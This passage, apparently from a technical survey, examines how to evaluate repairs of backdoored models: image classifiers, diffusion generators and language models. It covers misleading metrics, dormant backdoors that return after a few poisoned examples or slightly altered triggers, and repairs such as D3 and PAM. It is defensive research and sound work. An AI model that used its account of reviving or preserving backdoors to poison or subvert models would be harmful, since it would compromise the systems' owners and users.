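| Successful repair | 92% | 2.7% | 92% | Near zero |
| Collapse, always answers B | 25% | 0% | 25% | Zero |
| Trigger shifted to B | 92% | 0% | 25% | High |
| Collapse, always answers A | 25% | 100% | 25% | Zero |

Both models that fail by answering B have a lower ASR than the successful repair, because a working classifier occasionally mistakes a picture for A. The collapsed model also has a perfect matching loss. A model that always answers A has an ASR of 100%, even though the trigger no longer affects it.

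Clean accuracy and triggered accuracy together distinguish repair, collapse and trigger shifting. Both are high after a repair and low after a collapse, while a shifted trigger lowers only triggered accuracy. An intact backdoor also lowers only triggered accuracy, so the tester needs the ASR to tell it from a shifted trigger. All three measures are necessary. Without clean accuracy, for example, the model that always answers B looks the same as the one with the shifted trigger.

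### Which triggered inputs to count

Chapagain and colleagues use "label-flip rate" to mean an ASR that excludes inputs from the target class. If a tester included those inputs, the successfully repaired model in the table would have an ASR of 25%, mostly from pictures of A that it classified correctly.

Triggered accuracy, by contrast, should include the target class. If the film-review classifier from earlier learned that the trigger means "negative", its ASR would be zero and its accuracy on negative reviews with the trigger would be 100%. Its mistakes would appear only if the tester also inserted the trigger into positive reviews, so Chapagain and colleagues insert it into every test text.

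*BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used software benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. If the test excludes inputs from the target class, the ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered inputs assigned to a wrong class other than the target. The exclusion is needed because a picture of A classified as A would count towards both figures. For the shifted trigger in the table, the ASR is 0% and the robust accuracy is 33%, so the other 67% of triggered inputs go to wrong classes other than the target. With only two classes the shortfall is always zero, so it can't reveal a shift.

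A trigger can lower accuracy even in a model that never had a backdoor, as the yellow square did with road signs. Chapagain and colleagues' retrained film-review model classified 96% of reviews correctly when the trigger was a rare word, but only 79% when it was an unusual sentence structure. They therefore mainly measure the absolute difference between the repaired and retrained models' accuracy on inputs with the trigger.

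This difference can be zero even if the two models make mistakes on different texts, so it is useful to also report the share of triggered inputs on which they agree. A signed difference would also avoid penalising repairs for doing better than the retrained model, as happened to TICU in five settings.

### What overall clean accuracy hides

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured clean accuracy class by class. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they used D3, a repair that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. The ASR fell to 0.05% and clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points. Yet in each of three runs, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes easily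 offset.

Song and colleagues define the loss of class $c$ as

$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}\big),$$

where $A_c$ is the model's clean accuracy on that class. They report the largest $D_c$ and the average over the worst-affected fifth of the classes. The average shows whether the damage goes beyond a single class.

Repairs sometimes reduce accuracy most on the target class. One repair that prunes neurons lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.9 points, but lowered accuracy on the target class by 52 points. However, in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected, so checking it alone is not enough.

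CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class, so some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. If a repair randomly changed about 20 answers in each class, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, the worst-hit of the 100 classes would lose about 11 points. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for losses of 25 or 52 points.

When a repair lowers clean accuracy, removing the backdoor may not be the cause, since the same training might harm any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) check this in *TARE* by running the repair on a "never-poisoned" twin, a model trained the same way but without the backdoor. (BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so they used at most ten poisoned images and checked that no backdoor resulted.) In a test with the BadNets attack, seven of eight repairs lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points. The eighth, which unlearns suspicious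 training examples, ruined most of the twins they tried it on. Abad and colleagues also recommend reporting how a defence affects a clean model, and found that most papers don't discuss this effect.

Testing repairs on the twin can also show why some of them seem to improve a model. BackdoorBench trains the models for three of its sixteen attacks without ever lowering the learning rate, the size of the training steps. This leaves them less accurate than they could be, so almost any further training helps. Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of two attacks and ran fine-tuning and two related repairs on the resulting twins. For WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, the twins gained an average of 1.84 points of accuracy when trained with the benchmark's constant learning rate, but lost 0.78 when the rate was lowered during training. For BadNets, whose usual schedule lowers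 the rate, the twins lost 0.50 points with that schedule and gained 2.08 with the constant rate. The gains therefore came from making up for poor training, not from removing a backdoor.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Comparing accuracy losses between two papers can therefore be misleading if the papers used different amounts of clean data.

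BackdoorBench combines the fall in ASR and the loss of clean accuracy into a defence effectiveness rating, which counts a gain in accuracy as no loss. Because the rating does not include triggered accuracy, the shifted trigger in the four-class example would get the highest possible score.

### Divergence on clean prompts

A prompt to a language model often has no single correct answer, so Kim and colleagues use the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions on clean prompts, averaged over the tokens of a reply. The backdoored model generates replies to 200 prompts, and both models then predict each token of those replies.

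The divergence measures how much a model has changed, which may differ from how much worse it has become. Kim and colleagues applied several repairs to backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. After CROW, which makes hidden vectors change more gradually between layers, the average divergence was 0.64 nats per token. The model lost 14.8% of its score on ability tests and gave harmful answers about 20 percentage points more often. Another repair, BD-VAX, produced a larger divergence of 0.73 but raised the ability score by 1.6%. A low divergence also doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, since an unrepaired model has a divergence of zero.

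A tester can measure the trigger's effect by computing the divergence between the repaired model's predictions on the triggered prompt and the backdoored model's predictions on the clean one. Averaging the divergence over tokens can hide a backdoor that acts at a single point, such as one that inserts a malicious line into a program. Suppose the backdoored model is certain of the next token on the clean prompt, but the repaired model gives that token a probability of only 1% on the triggered prompt. The divergence there is 4.6 nats, but over an answer of 500 tokens it adds only 0.009 nats to the average. Reporting the largest divergence in each answer alongside the average would reveal the backdoor.

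### Pictures from an image generator

If the trigger now makes an image generator produce a different fixed picture, the attack success rate (ASR) is zero, because it counts only pictures close to the attacker's target.

To compute the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the measure of picture quality from the Elijah tests, testers use a separate image-recognition network to turn each picture into a vector of features. If the real pictures' vectors have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

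$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A generator that always makes the same picture has $\Sigma_g=0$, so its FID is at least the total variance of the real pictures' features. The FID on plain noise therefore detects collapse, but it does not depend on what the model does when the trigger is present. Finding a shifted trigger requires a second FID, computed on pictures made from triggered noise.

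A simpler check is output diversity. With $g(\varepsilon)$ for the picture generated from noise $\varepsilon$, the average distance between two pictures made with the trigger $\tau$ is

$$V(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2}\big\|g(\varepsilon_1+\tau)-g(\varepsilon_2+\tau)\big\| .$$

If the trigger produces one fixed picture, whether or not it is the attacker's target, $V(\tau)$ is close to zero while $V(0)$, the diversity without the trigger, is normal. In a collapsed model, both are close to zero. Diversity does not depend on what the pictures show, so a face generator that makes many different cats whenever the trigger is present could have a normal $V(\tau)$, though its FID on triggered noise would be poor.

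Triggered noise is unusual input for any generator, so even a clean one may make worse pictures from it. A never-poisoned model is again the fairest comparison. The FID also tends to be too high when it is computed from few pictures. An and colleagues tested Elijah with 2,048 pictures, but the standard feature vectors have 2,048 numbers, so the covariance of that many pictures must miss at least one direction of variation. A fair comparison of FIDs therefore needs equal numbers of pictures.

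### Judging written answers

A program that searches replies for certain words can overcount or undercount successful attacks. To test a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests, Kim and colleagues count a reply as a successful attack if it contains words such as "sorry", "I do not" or "will not", but a helpful answer may contain these too. They also apply the rule to prompts without the trigger to see how often it counts those replies.

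Searching for one exact sentence has the opposite problem. In 2026, a researcher re-tested two published repairs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models had a backdoor that made them refuse with a fixed sentence whenever the prompt contained a phrase about the current year. One repair, head ablation, switches off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. The other sums those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracts the resulting steering vector from one of the model's layers.

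The researcher tested each repair on 256 prompts that had played no part in training. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the replies into four categories: good, strange (an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or small slips), wrong, and refused. If $g$ is the share of good answers on triggered prompts after the repair and $g_0$ the share expected without a backdoor, the remaining effect of the trigger is

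$$1-\frac{g}{g_0}.$$

For the steering vector on Llama-2, $g$ was 30% and $g_0$ was 66%, so about 54% of the trigger's effect remained. The repair's apparent success was therefore 46%, down from 95% when measured by the exact sentence. On Qwen2.5 it fell from 75% to 28%. Head ablation on Llama-2 had appeared to stop about 30% of the refusals, but counting refusals in any wording, it had stopped only about 1%. The model had mostly reworded its refusals, with 58 of the 256 replies beginning with some version of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

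The choice of measure also affected which layer looked best. Judged by whether the exact sentence appeared, the best place to subtract the vector in Llama-2 was layer 20, but about 70% of the replies there were the same refusal with the first words missing. The 46% success rate comes from layer 11. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would have used layer 20 and had a success rate of only about 5%.

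The researcher also labelled 280 replies by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them, or 91%. After reviewing the 24 disagreements, the researcher concluded that Gemini was wrong in 13 and the hand label in 11, which gives Gemini an accuracy of 95%. This is probably a little too high, because it assumes that every label they agreed on was correct and because the researcher had read Gemini's reasons before deciding. But errors of this size could not explain a drop from 95% to 46%.

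As the researcher switched off more heads, both models also began to refuse some harmless requests that didn't contain the trigger. These refusals started no later than the improvement on triggered prompts, so switching off heads never gave the improvement without the refusals.

This is one person's reproduction, and it tests only one type of backdoor, a fixed refusal that a model can easily rephrase. Neither repair trains the model to match outputs, so the results are better evidence about how to score repairs than about how well the repairs in earlier sections work.

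Averaging grades, such as the 1-to-5 scores in the tests of UNMASK, can also hide failures. If 5% of a model's answers drop from 4 to 1, the average falls by only 0.15. The share of very low grades should therefore accompany the average.

### How many trials are enough

An ASR of zero in a test does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the trigger works with probability $p$ on each input, independently, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

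$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

After 100 trials without a success, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 200, the number Kim and colleagues use for each backdoor, it could be 1.5%. With 16 pictures, the number Truong and Le probably used, it could be 17%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Even low rates are useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. A trigger that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

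The formula also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of those the model will receive. If all the test prompts are short questions in English, the limit doesn't apply to long documents or other languages, and it covers only the trigger tested.

More trials can't make up for testing too few backdoors. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on prompts that contained the known trigger but had normal answers. The average ASR over six backdoors was 29%, but it was at most 0.5% for four of them, and 84% and 92% for the two that inserted a line of code. Small differences in accuracy should also be interpreted with care. The test set of news topics used by Chapagain and colleagues has 1,000 texts, so a difference of half a percentage point is just five texts.

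### What to report

A report on a repair should include:

1. Clean accuracy before and after the repair, overall and for the worst-affected classes.
2. The ASR on inputs from outside the target class, the rule for counting a success, and the result of the same rule on clean inputs.
3. Triggered accuracy on inputs from every class, and its signed difference from that of a retrained or never-poisoned model.
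4. For image generators, the FID and output diversity with and without the trigger, and the number of pictures.
5. For language models, the share of good answers with and without the trigger, and how often the judge agrees with human labels.
6. The effect of the same repair on a model without a backdoor, and the amount of clean data it used.
7. The number of trials, the highest ASR compatible with the result, and separate figures for each backdoor and training run.

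## Testing whether the backdoor is only dormant

A repair can bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero and still leave much of the backdoor in the weights. A variant of the earlier made-up backdoor computes $a_1u_1+a_2u_2$ from two input features, with both weights initially 1, and produces the target output when the sum reaches 1.5. The attacker's trigger has $u_1=u_2=1$, so its sum is 2. The defender's search finds a different pattern, $u_1=1.5$ and $u_2=0$, whose sum of 1.5 also produces the target output. Training the network to ignore that pattern lowers $a_1$ to 0 but leaves $a_2$ at 1. The attacker's trigger now has a sum of only 1, so it fails every time.

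Three tests would expose what is left of the backdoor. A new search would find the pattern $u_1=0$, $u_2=1.5$. Further training on poisoned examples would have to raise the trigger's sum by only 0.5, compared with 1.5 in a network that never had the backdoor. A slightly stronger version of the original trigger, with $u_2=1.5$, would work immediately. If the defender had trained on the attacker's own trigger until its sum reached zero, both weights would have fallen to zero together, and all three tests would have found nothing.

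### Searching again for a trigger

While developing Elijah, An and colleagues found the second trigger in a model that generated a picture of a hat whenever the input noise contained a stop sign. After 20 updates with only the two frozen-copy terms, the stop sign no longer produced the hat, but a new search returned another pattern that did.

The new pattern led to the attacker's own picture, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. There is no reason to expect a model that never had the backdoor to turn any noise pattern into that particular hat.

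An and colleagues then added the ordinary training loss on clean pictures. This loss involves no trigger, so it can help remove the second trigger only indirectly, by making it safe to train for longer. We don't know whether it did, because they ran the search and the repair once on each model and report no further search of the models they repaired with the full loss. The average 99% fall in the ASR is therefore no evidence that a second search would have failed to find a trigger.

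Even if they had searched again and found nothing, the search might have missed a working trigger. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, tried Elijah's search on four groups of models with backdoors from VillanDiffusion, an attack that works on several types of diffusion model. The patterns it found produced the target picture between 0% and 12% of the time, depending on the group. Diff-Cleanse's own search, which looks for a pattern that makes the generated pictures resemble one another, found patterns that worked 83% to 100% of the time. Nobody had repaired these models, so a tester who relied on Elijah's search could have passed a model whose backdoor was fully intact. A sensible check is to run the search on the model before the repair and confirm that it finds a working trigger.

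A search can also find triggers that no attacker planted. Jiang and colleagues observed that even clean diffusion models have "natural" triggers, patterns that make the generated pictures alike. These pictures are usually noise or a single plain colour, so the team's search penalises pictures whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is extremely low or high. Without this penalty, the accuracy of their detector on VillanDiffusion models and clean ones fell from 97% to 51%. A second trigger found in a repaired model is therefore convincing evidence of a dormant backdoor only if it produces the attacker's picture, or at least a recognisable picture of a kind that the same search never gets from clean models. The penalty might also make the search miss a backdoor whose target is a plain black picture.

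Diff-Cleanse also includes a repair step. It removes the 1% to 2% of the network's channels (groups of neurons that each compute one feature) that matter most for the inverted trigger relative to clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest on clean pictures. Jiang and colleagues report that backdoors tended to come back during fine-tuning when they removed individual weights, and that removing whole channels largely prevented this. If a backdoor can come back this way, an owner who adapts the model to a new task with harmless data could revive it by accident.

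Jiang and colleagues directly tested a frozen copy as a retention term during fine-tuning, which the experiments on Elijah did not do. They compared the ordinary clean loss with a version that also matched the unpruned model's outputs on clean inputs. The added term reduced the damage to picture quality in all eight groups of models. On average, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rose by 3.4 points with the term and by 5.3 without it, while ASR fell by the same amount in both cases.

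### Relearning from a few poisoned examples

Min and colleagues ran their relearning test on three network designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes). Their four attacks used a checkerboard patch in one corner, faint noise over the whole picture, an invisible pattern computed separately for each picture, and a trigger placed only in pictures that already belonged to the target class.

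They applied five existing repairs. ANP prunes neurons, and I-BAU trains against the worst-case change to the images. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network towards weights around which the loss stays low, while FST reinitialises the last layer and trains the network away from its old solution. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains on images that contain the reconstruction. They then gave every repaired classifier the same brief training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. For the two larger sets of classes, between 10 and 35 images were poisoned.

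The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four attacks. The attacker had originally poisoned 5% of the training data.

| Model | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the real trigger and correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
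| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM, Min and colleagues' own repair | 2.2% | 4.6% |

FST reduced the ASR to the level of a model that was never poisoned, but relearning restored the backdoor almost completely. The ASR before relearning therefore did not predict how much of the backdoor would return.

The first two rows are controls, and both models stayed below 3% on average. The never-poisoned model did not learn the backdoor, which rules out the explanation that a handful of poisoned images can teach it to any network. The other models relapsed, but the one repaired with the real trigger did not, so fine-tuning can sometimes erase a learned backdoor.

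A never-poisoned model put through the same repair before the relearning test would have been a useful additional control. Pruning or reinitialising part of a network might help it learn any new rule faster, including a backdoor. The gap of more than 80 points is probably too large for this to explain the whole result, but it could explain some of the differences between repairs.

The test works only if the number of poisoned images falls within a narrow range. Five images with the checkerboard patch left the never-poisoned ResNet-18's ASR at 0.2% but restored the ASR to 100% in models repaired by each of the five existing methods. Min and colleagues note that ten such images would raise the clean model's ASR considerably, which would make the comparison meaningless. With the faint noise, a single poisoned image raised the clean model's ASR from 0.9% to 8.1%. A tester therefore has to use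 a clean model first to set the number of images for each trigger.

Not every backdoor returned. After FT-SAM, the attack that poisons only the target class reached an ASR of just 12% on DenseNet-161. After I-BAU, two of the four backdoors on ResNet-50 reached 18% and 24%. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, ANP's repair of the faint-noise backdoor held completely, with an ASR of 0.8% after relearning, compared with 2.8% for the clean model. ANP failed the test on the other two backdoors planted at that rate. One good result is therefore weak evidence that a method will work against another attack or on another network.

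### What an exact trigger is worth

The row for BTI matters most to anyone who plans to match outputs with an inverted trigger. BTI and the repair with the real trigger were almost equally good before relearning, but afterwards BTI's ASR was 92%, compared with 2% for the repair with the real trigger. The gap was smaller but still large on the other datasets, where BTI's ASR rose to between 38% and 77% while the other repair's stayed below 2%. Min and colleagues conclude that current methods of reconstructing triggers miss some of the features that the backdoor uses, as happened with $u_2$ in the made-up example.

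But the two repairs also train differently, so the trigger may not account for the entire gap. Results for PAM show that it cannot be the only factor. PAM trains on the same reconstructed triggers as BTI, with correct labels, but computes each update at a point between the current weights and the backdoored ones, which pushes the repaired model further from its starting point. Its ASR after relearning averaged 4.6% on ResNet-18. An approximate trigger can therefore be enough if training moves the model far enough from its starting point.

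Min and colleagues set the size of PAM's extra step separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a defender would not know which attack to expect. PAM was also weaker against the invisible per-picture trigger, whose success rate returned to 14% on ResNet-50 and on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 3% for clean models.

The inverted trigger's quality may matter less for pruning. In Diff-Cleanse, removing the channels that responded to a poor inverted trigger still brought the real trigger's ASR close to zero. But BTI also achieved a low ASR before relearning, so this result does not show that the backdoor was gone.

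None of these repairs uses a matching loss, but the one with the real trigger is similar to matching. It trains the network to give the correct label on triggered images. Matching would train it toward nearly the same labels, because the frozen copy's predictions on the clean versions are mostly correct. Matching with the exact trigger should therefore leave little of the backdoor in an image classifier. Matching with an inverted trigger is more like BTI, so a defender should expect a dormant backdoor until a test shows otherwise.

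For language models, a defender can get the exact trigger from an attack. UNMASK picks the trigger word out of a prompt that an attacker has sent, so its repair can use that word. But having the exact trigger doesn't guarantee that the repair will work. Kim and colleagues tried to remove six backdoors by fine-tuning on triggered prompts, and two were still active afterwards.

### Searching near the original trigger

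An attacker who cannot change the weights may still be able to alter the trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested how much an altered trigger can achieve. They also proposed the backdoor existence coefficient to measure what remains of the backdoor inside the network.

To compute the coefficient, they first find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model whose activity changes most when the trigger is present. They then feed triggered images to the repaired model and compare the activity of the same neurons with that in the backdoored model. The comparison gives a similarity $S^{(l)}$ for layer $l$, which is 1 if the two patterns of activity are the same up to rotation and scale. The coefficient rescales this similarity with the help of a clean model and averages it over the $N$ layers:

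$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}} .$$

The score is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.3 in the clean model and 0.86 in the repaired model, that layer contributes 0.8.

Zhu and colleagues found high coefficients in repaired models whose ASR was close to zero. The coefficient was notably high for FST, which disconnects the backdoor mainly by replacing the last layer. It was relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU (the method that looks for errors shared with a frozen copy), perhaps because their training resembles adversarial training.

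A high coefficient shows that the network still processes triggered images much as it did before the repair, but not that this activity is still connected to the target output. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked whether models with higher coefficients were easier to reactivate, and found a strong correlation for most attacks. However, each correlation compares only six repairs. Computing the coefficient also requires the real trigger, the backdoored model and a clean model, so it is more useful to researchers than to someone who has downloaded a suspect model.

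They searched for a single change to the trigger that would reactivate the backdoor on all images, altering each colour value by at most 5% of its range. They tested six repairs against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 17% after the repairs. With the altered trigger, it rose to 94% when the search could use the model's weights and to 60% when it could use only the model's output scores.

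Changes computed on some repaired models also worked on others, with average ASRs between 70% and almost 100%. The average for FT-SAM is doubtful because its seven figures in this transfer test match, to two decimal places, those for I-BAU in the test with access to the weights. One set is almost certainly a copying error.

Zhu and colleagues got similar results with CLIP. CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning repair designed for CLIP, had lowered the ASR to 27% on average, but the altered triggers raised it to 80%.

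Min and colleagues used a different search, which computes a separate change for each image. They looked for changes that made the repaired model's answers match those of the model that had relearned the backdoor. These changes raised the ASR by 66 percentage points, averaged over five repairs. The same kind of change had little effect on images without the trigger, so the effect still depended partly on the trigger. When the changes were tested on repairs they had not been computed for, the average ASR was only 32%.

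### Subtracting what a clean model does

One objection to all these results is that any network can be poisoned again or fooled by a carefully computed change to its input. What remains of the backdoor should therefore be measured by how much more vulnerable the repaired model is than a clean model given the same dose of poison, or tested with the same search and the same limit on the change.

This correction is large for the altered triggers. Zhu and colleagues also ran their search on clean models, and the table gives the average success rates.

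| Network and images | Clean model, weights known | Repaired model, weights known | Clean model, scores only | Repaired model, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 94% | 57% | 60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 71% | 14% | 41% |
| ResNet-18, road signs | 53% | 67% | 51% | 62% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 69% | 85% | 44% | 51% |
| Average | 62% | 79% | 41% | 53% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the search raised the ASR of repaired models by 77 points, but it also reached 85% on models without a backdoor. Only the difference between repaired and clean models is evidence of residue, and it was 9 points when the search used the weights and 3 when it used only output scores. Part of the 3-point difference comes from weak repairs. Two of the six repairs had left average ASRs of 57% and 29%, so some of their backdoors were never dormant. For the other four, the search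 that used only output scores reached 58%, practically the same as for clean models.

The excess is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, about 31 and 27 points. One reason may be that the limit on the change was too large for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues found that with a large enough limit, the search succeeds almost every time on all repaired models, so no difference can show. Comparing repaired and clean models at several smaller limits would separate them better. The CLIP results need the same comparison before anyone can attribute the increase to a surviving backdoor.

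Min and colleagues built the correction into their search by penalising changes that also worked on the model repaired with the real trigger. But a search for inputs on which two networks disagree will often find some, regardless of how the networks were trained. The missing control is the reverse search, for changes that produce the target output in the clean model but not in the repaired one. If that search failed, the case for a surviving backdoor would be much stronger.

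The objection weakens the relearning result least. With the checkerboard patch, the repaired models and the clean one differed by almost 100 points after training on the same five images.

A dormant backdoor matters when an attacker controls only a little of the training data. With more control, the attacker could plant a new backdoor and would have little need of the old one. In Min and colleagues' experiments, five poisoned images did almost nothing to a clean model but were enough to bring the old backdoor back in full. A new owner could miss that many when filtering the training data.

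A defender without a clean model could use the repaired model as its own control by training one copy on the suspected trigger and other copies on new, unrelated patterns of similar size and contrast. If the suspected trigger can be learned from clearly fewer examples than any of the new patterns, the repaired model probably retains some trace of it. The comparison needs several unrelated patterns because some patterns are easier to learn than others.

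### Evidence on newer repairs

Some recent work treats the return of a backdoor as part of the problem to solve. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), repair image classifiers with a small set of clean images and no trigger. They first make a copy of the model forget its normal task, and the class that it still favours is the suspected target $c$. They then train the model on clean images from the other classes with the penalty

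$$\max\!\big(0,\;z_c-\max_{j\neq c}z_j+3\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The penalty is zero once the suspected class trails the leading class by at least 3. Finally they delete the inputs to the last layer whose connections to the suspected class changed most during this training, and fine-tune briefly.

For seven attacks on CIFAR-10, including BadNets, the method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 94–100% to below 1%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points.

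Widening the margin could by itself make a backdoor dormant. Suppose the target class's logit trails by 4 on clean images and the trigger adds 6 to it, so the target class wins by 2. If the repair widens the gap to 8, the target class loses by 2 and the ASR is zero, although the trigger still adds 6. A slightly stronger trigger might succeed. With two classes, the trigger still raises the target's probability from 0.03% to 12%, and a matching loss would reflect that increase.

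Yang and colleagues delete connections for this reason, to cut the path from the trigger's features to the target class, and they claim that the method prevents reactivation in later training. Their design addresses the rebound that can occur during fine-tuning on clean data, but relearning from poisoned examples is harder to withstand. FST also concentrates on the last layer, and its backdoors came back to 94% in the test by Min and colleagues, presumably because earlier layers still detected the trigger. The deletion could fail in the same way, so the most important test for this method is relearning, with a clean model as a comparison.

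Yang and colleagues also consider backdoors that are dormant from the start. An attacker can build a model in which the trigger does nothing until the owner compresses the model, either by storing its weights with fewer bits or by pruning it. They therefore repair the original model but measure the ASR on the compressed one, and they report that their method also works against these backdoors.

A matching loss would probably miss a backdoor that becomes active only when the model is compressed. Before compression, the outputs on triggered and clean inputs already agree, so the loss is close to zero and training barely changes the model. A defender who plans to compress a model should compute the matching loss on a compressed copy and run every test on the version they will deploy.

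There is much less evidence for language models. The low ASRs of UNMASK and TICU, like the results of Kim and colleagues, measure how repaired models respond to the triggers that the researchers had planted. They do not show how many poisoned examples it would take to restore those backdoors, or whether a reworded trigger would work. Huang and colleagues still found trigger-related words in some hidden layers of a repaired model, which is a reason to test for both. It is unknown whether those traces would have made the backdoor easier to relearn.

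## How far the weights have to change

Retention terms keep the repaired model close to the backdoored one. This protects its abilities, but it may also make the backdoor easier to restore, since a few poisoned examples can undo a small change. Some researchers therefore move the weights further from their backdoored values. Others argue that the direction of the change matters more than its size, and change only the small part of the weights that carries the backdoor.

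### Why fine-tuning stops too early

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined why training on clean images often leaves a backdoor in place. They fine-tuned image classifiers with four different backdoors, using all the clean training images so that a shortage of data could not be the reason. Then they drew a straight line from the backdoored weights $\theta$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and tested models along it:

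$$\theta_t=\theta+t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta),\qquad 0\le t\le 2 .$$

The model at $t=1$ is the fine-tuned one, and the model at $t=2$ has moved twice as far in the same direction. Up to $t=1$ the clean loss fell, but for every attack except BadNets the loss on poisoned examples stayed low, so the backdoor still worked. Between $t=1$ and $t=2$ the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply, while the clean loss barely changed. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough. A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so the gradient of the clean loss is small and fine-tuning changes the weights only a little.

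Wei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why distance should help. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on poisoned examples, measured against the attacker's target. If $\theta$ is a minimum of this loss, the slope there is zero, and a small displacement $d$ changes the loss by

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+d)-L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H\,d ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Doubling the displacement quadruples the increase. But the increase also depends on the direction of $d$. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving the weights by 0.2 in the first direction raises the loss by 2, while moving them ten times as far in the other raises it by only 0.02. A large distance therefore guarantees nothing by itself.

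### Moving away under a limit on the clean loss

The method that Wei and colleagues built on this idea, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), looks for the weights furthest from the backdoored ones that still keep the clean loss below a limit $\epsilon$. In practice it minimises

$$-\|\theta'_s-\theta_s\|+\lambda\max\!\big(0,\;L_{\text{task}}(\theta')-\epsilon\big),$$

where $\theta_s$ stands for the weights of the network's linear layers only. Measuring the distance over all the weights would make it easier for the model to overfit the small clean dataset. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the retention term switches off once the model gives the correct class a probability of about 90%, and from then on only the distance term acts.

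A model could also gain distance by making its last-layer weights larger, which would hardly change its answers. D3 prevents this by keeping the overall size of $\theta_s$ fixed. If that size is $R$ and $\varphi$ is the angle between the old and new weights, then

$$\|\theta'_s-\theta_s\|^2=2R^2(1-\cos\varphi),$$

so the method can increase the distance only by turning the weights in a new direction.

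Against the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, ordinary fine-tuning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%, while D3 reduced it to 0.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. D3 worked about as well with 2,500 images generated by a diffusion model as with real ones.

A stronger retention term preserved slightly more accuracy but much more of the backdoor. Averaged over three attacks, raising the term's weight $\lambda$ from 10 to 40 increased clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.5% but increased the ASR from 0.3% to 9.4%. Most of the increase in ASR came from the Blended attack, whose ASR rose to 23%.

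Song and colleagues found that D3 can reduce a single class's accuracy by about a quarter while overall accuracy rises. D3 also measures distance only in the linear layers, although earlier layers may detect the trigger. FST failed the relearning test despite its low ASR, possibly for the same reason, so a low ASR after D3 is not enough to show that the backdoor would be hard to relearn.

### The path back to the backdoor

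Min and colleagues used a similar line to explain why some repaired models relearn a backdoor so easily. They mixed the backdoored weights $\theta$ with the repaired weights $\theta'$,

$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta+t\,\theta',$$

and measured the ASR of each mixture. For the existing repairs, the ASR tended to climb above 20% once the mixture contained more than half of the backdoored weights. For the repair with the real trigger and correct labels, it stayed low until the mixture contained more than 80% of them.

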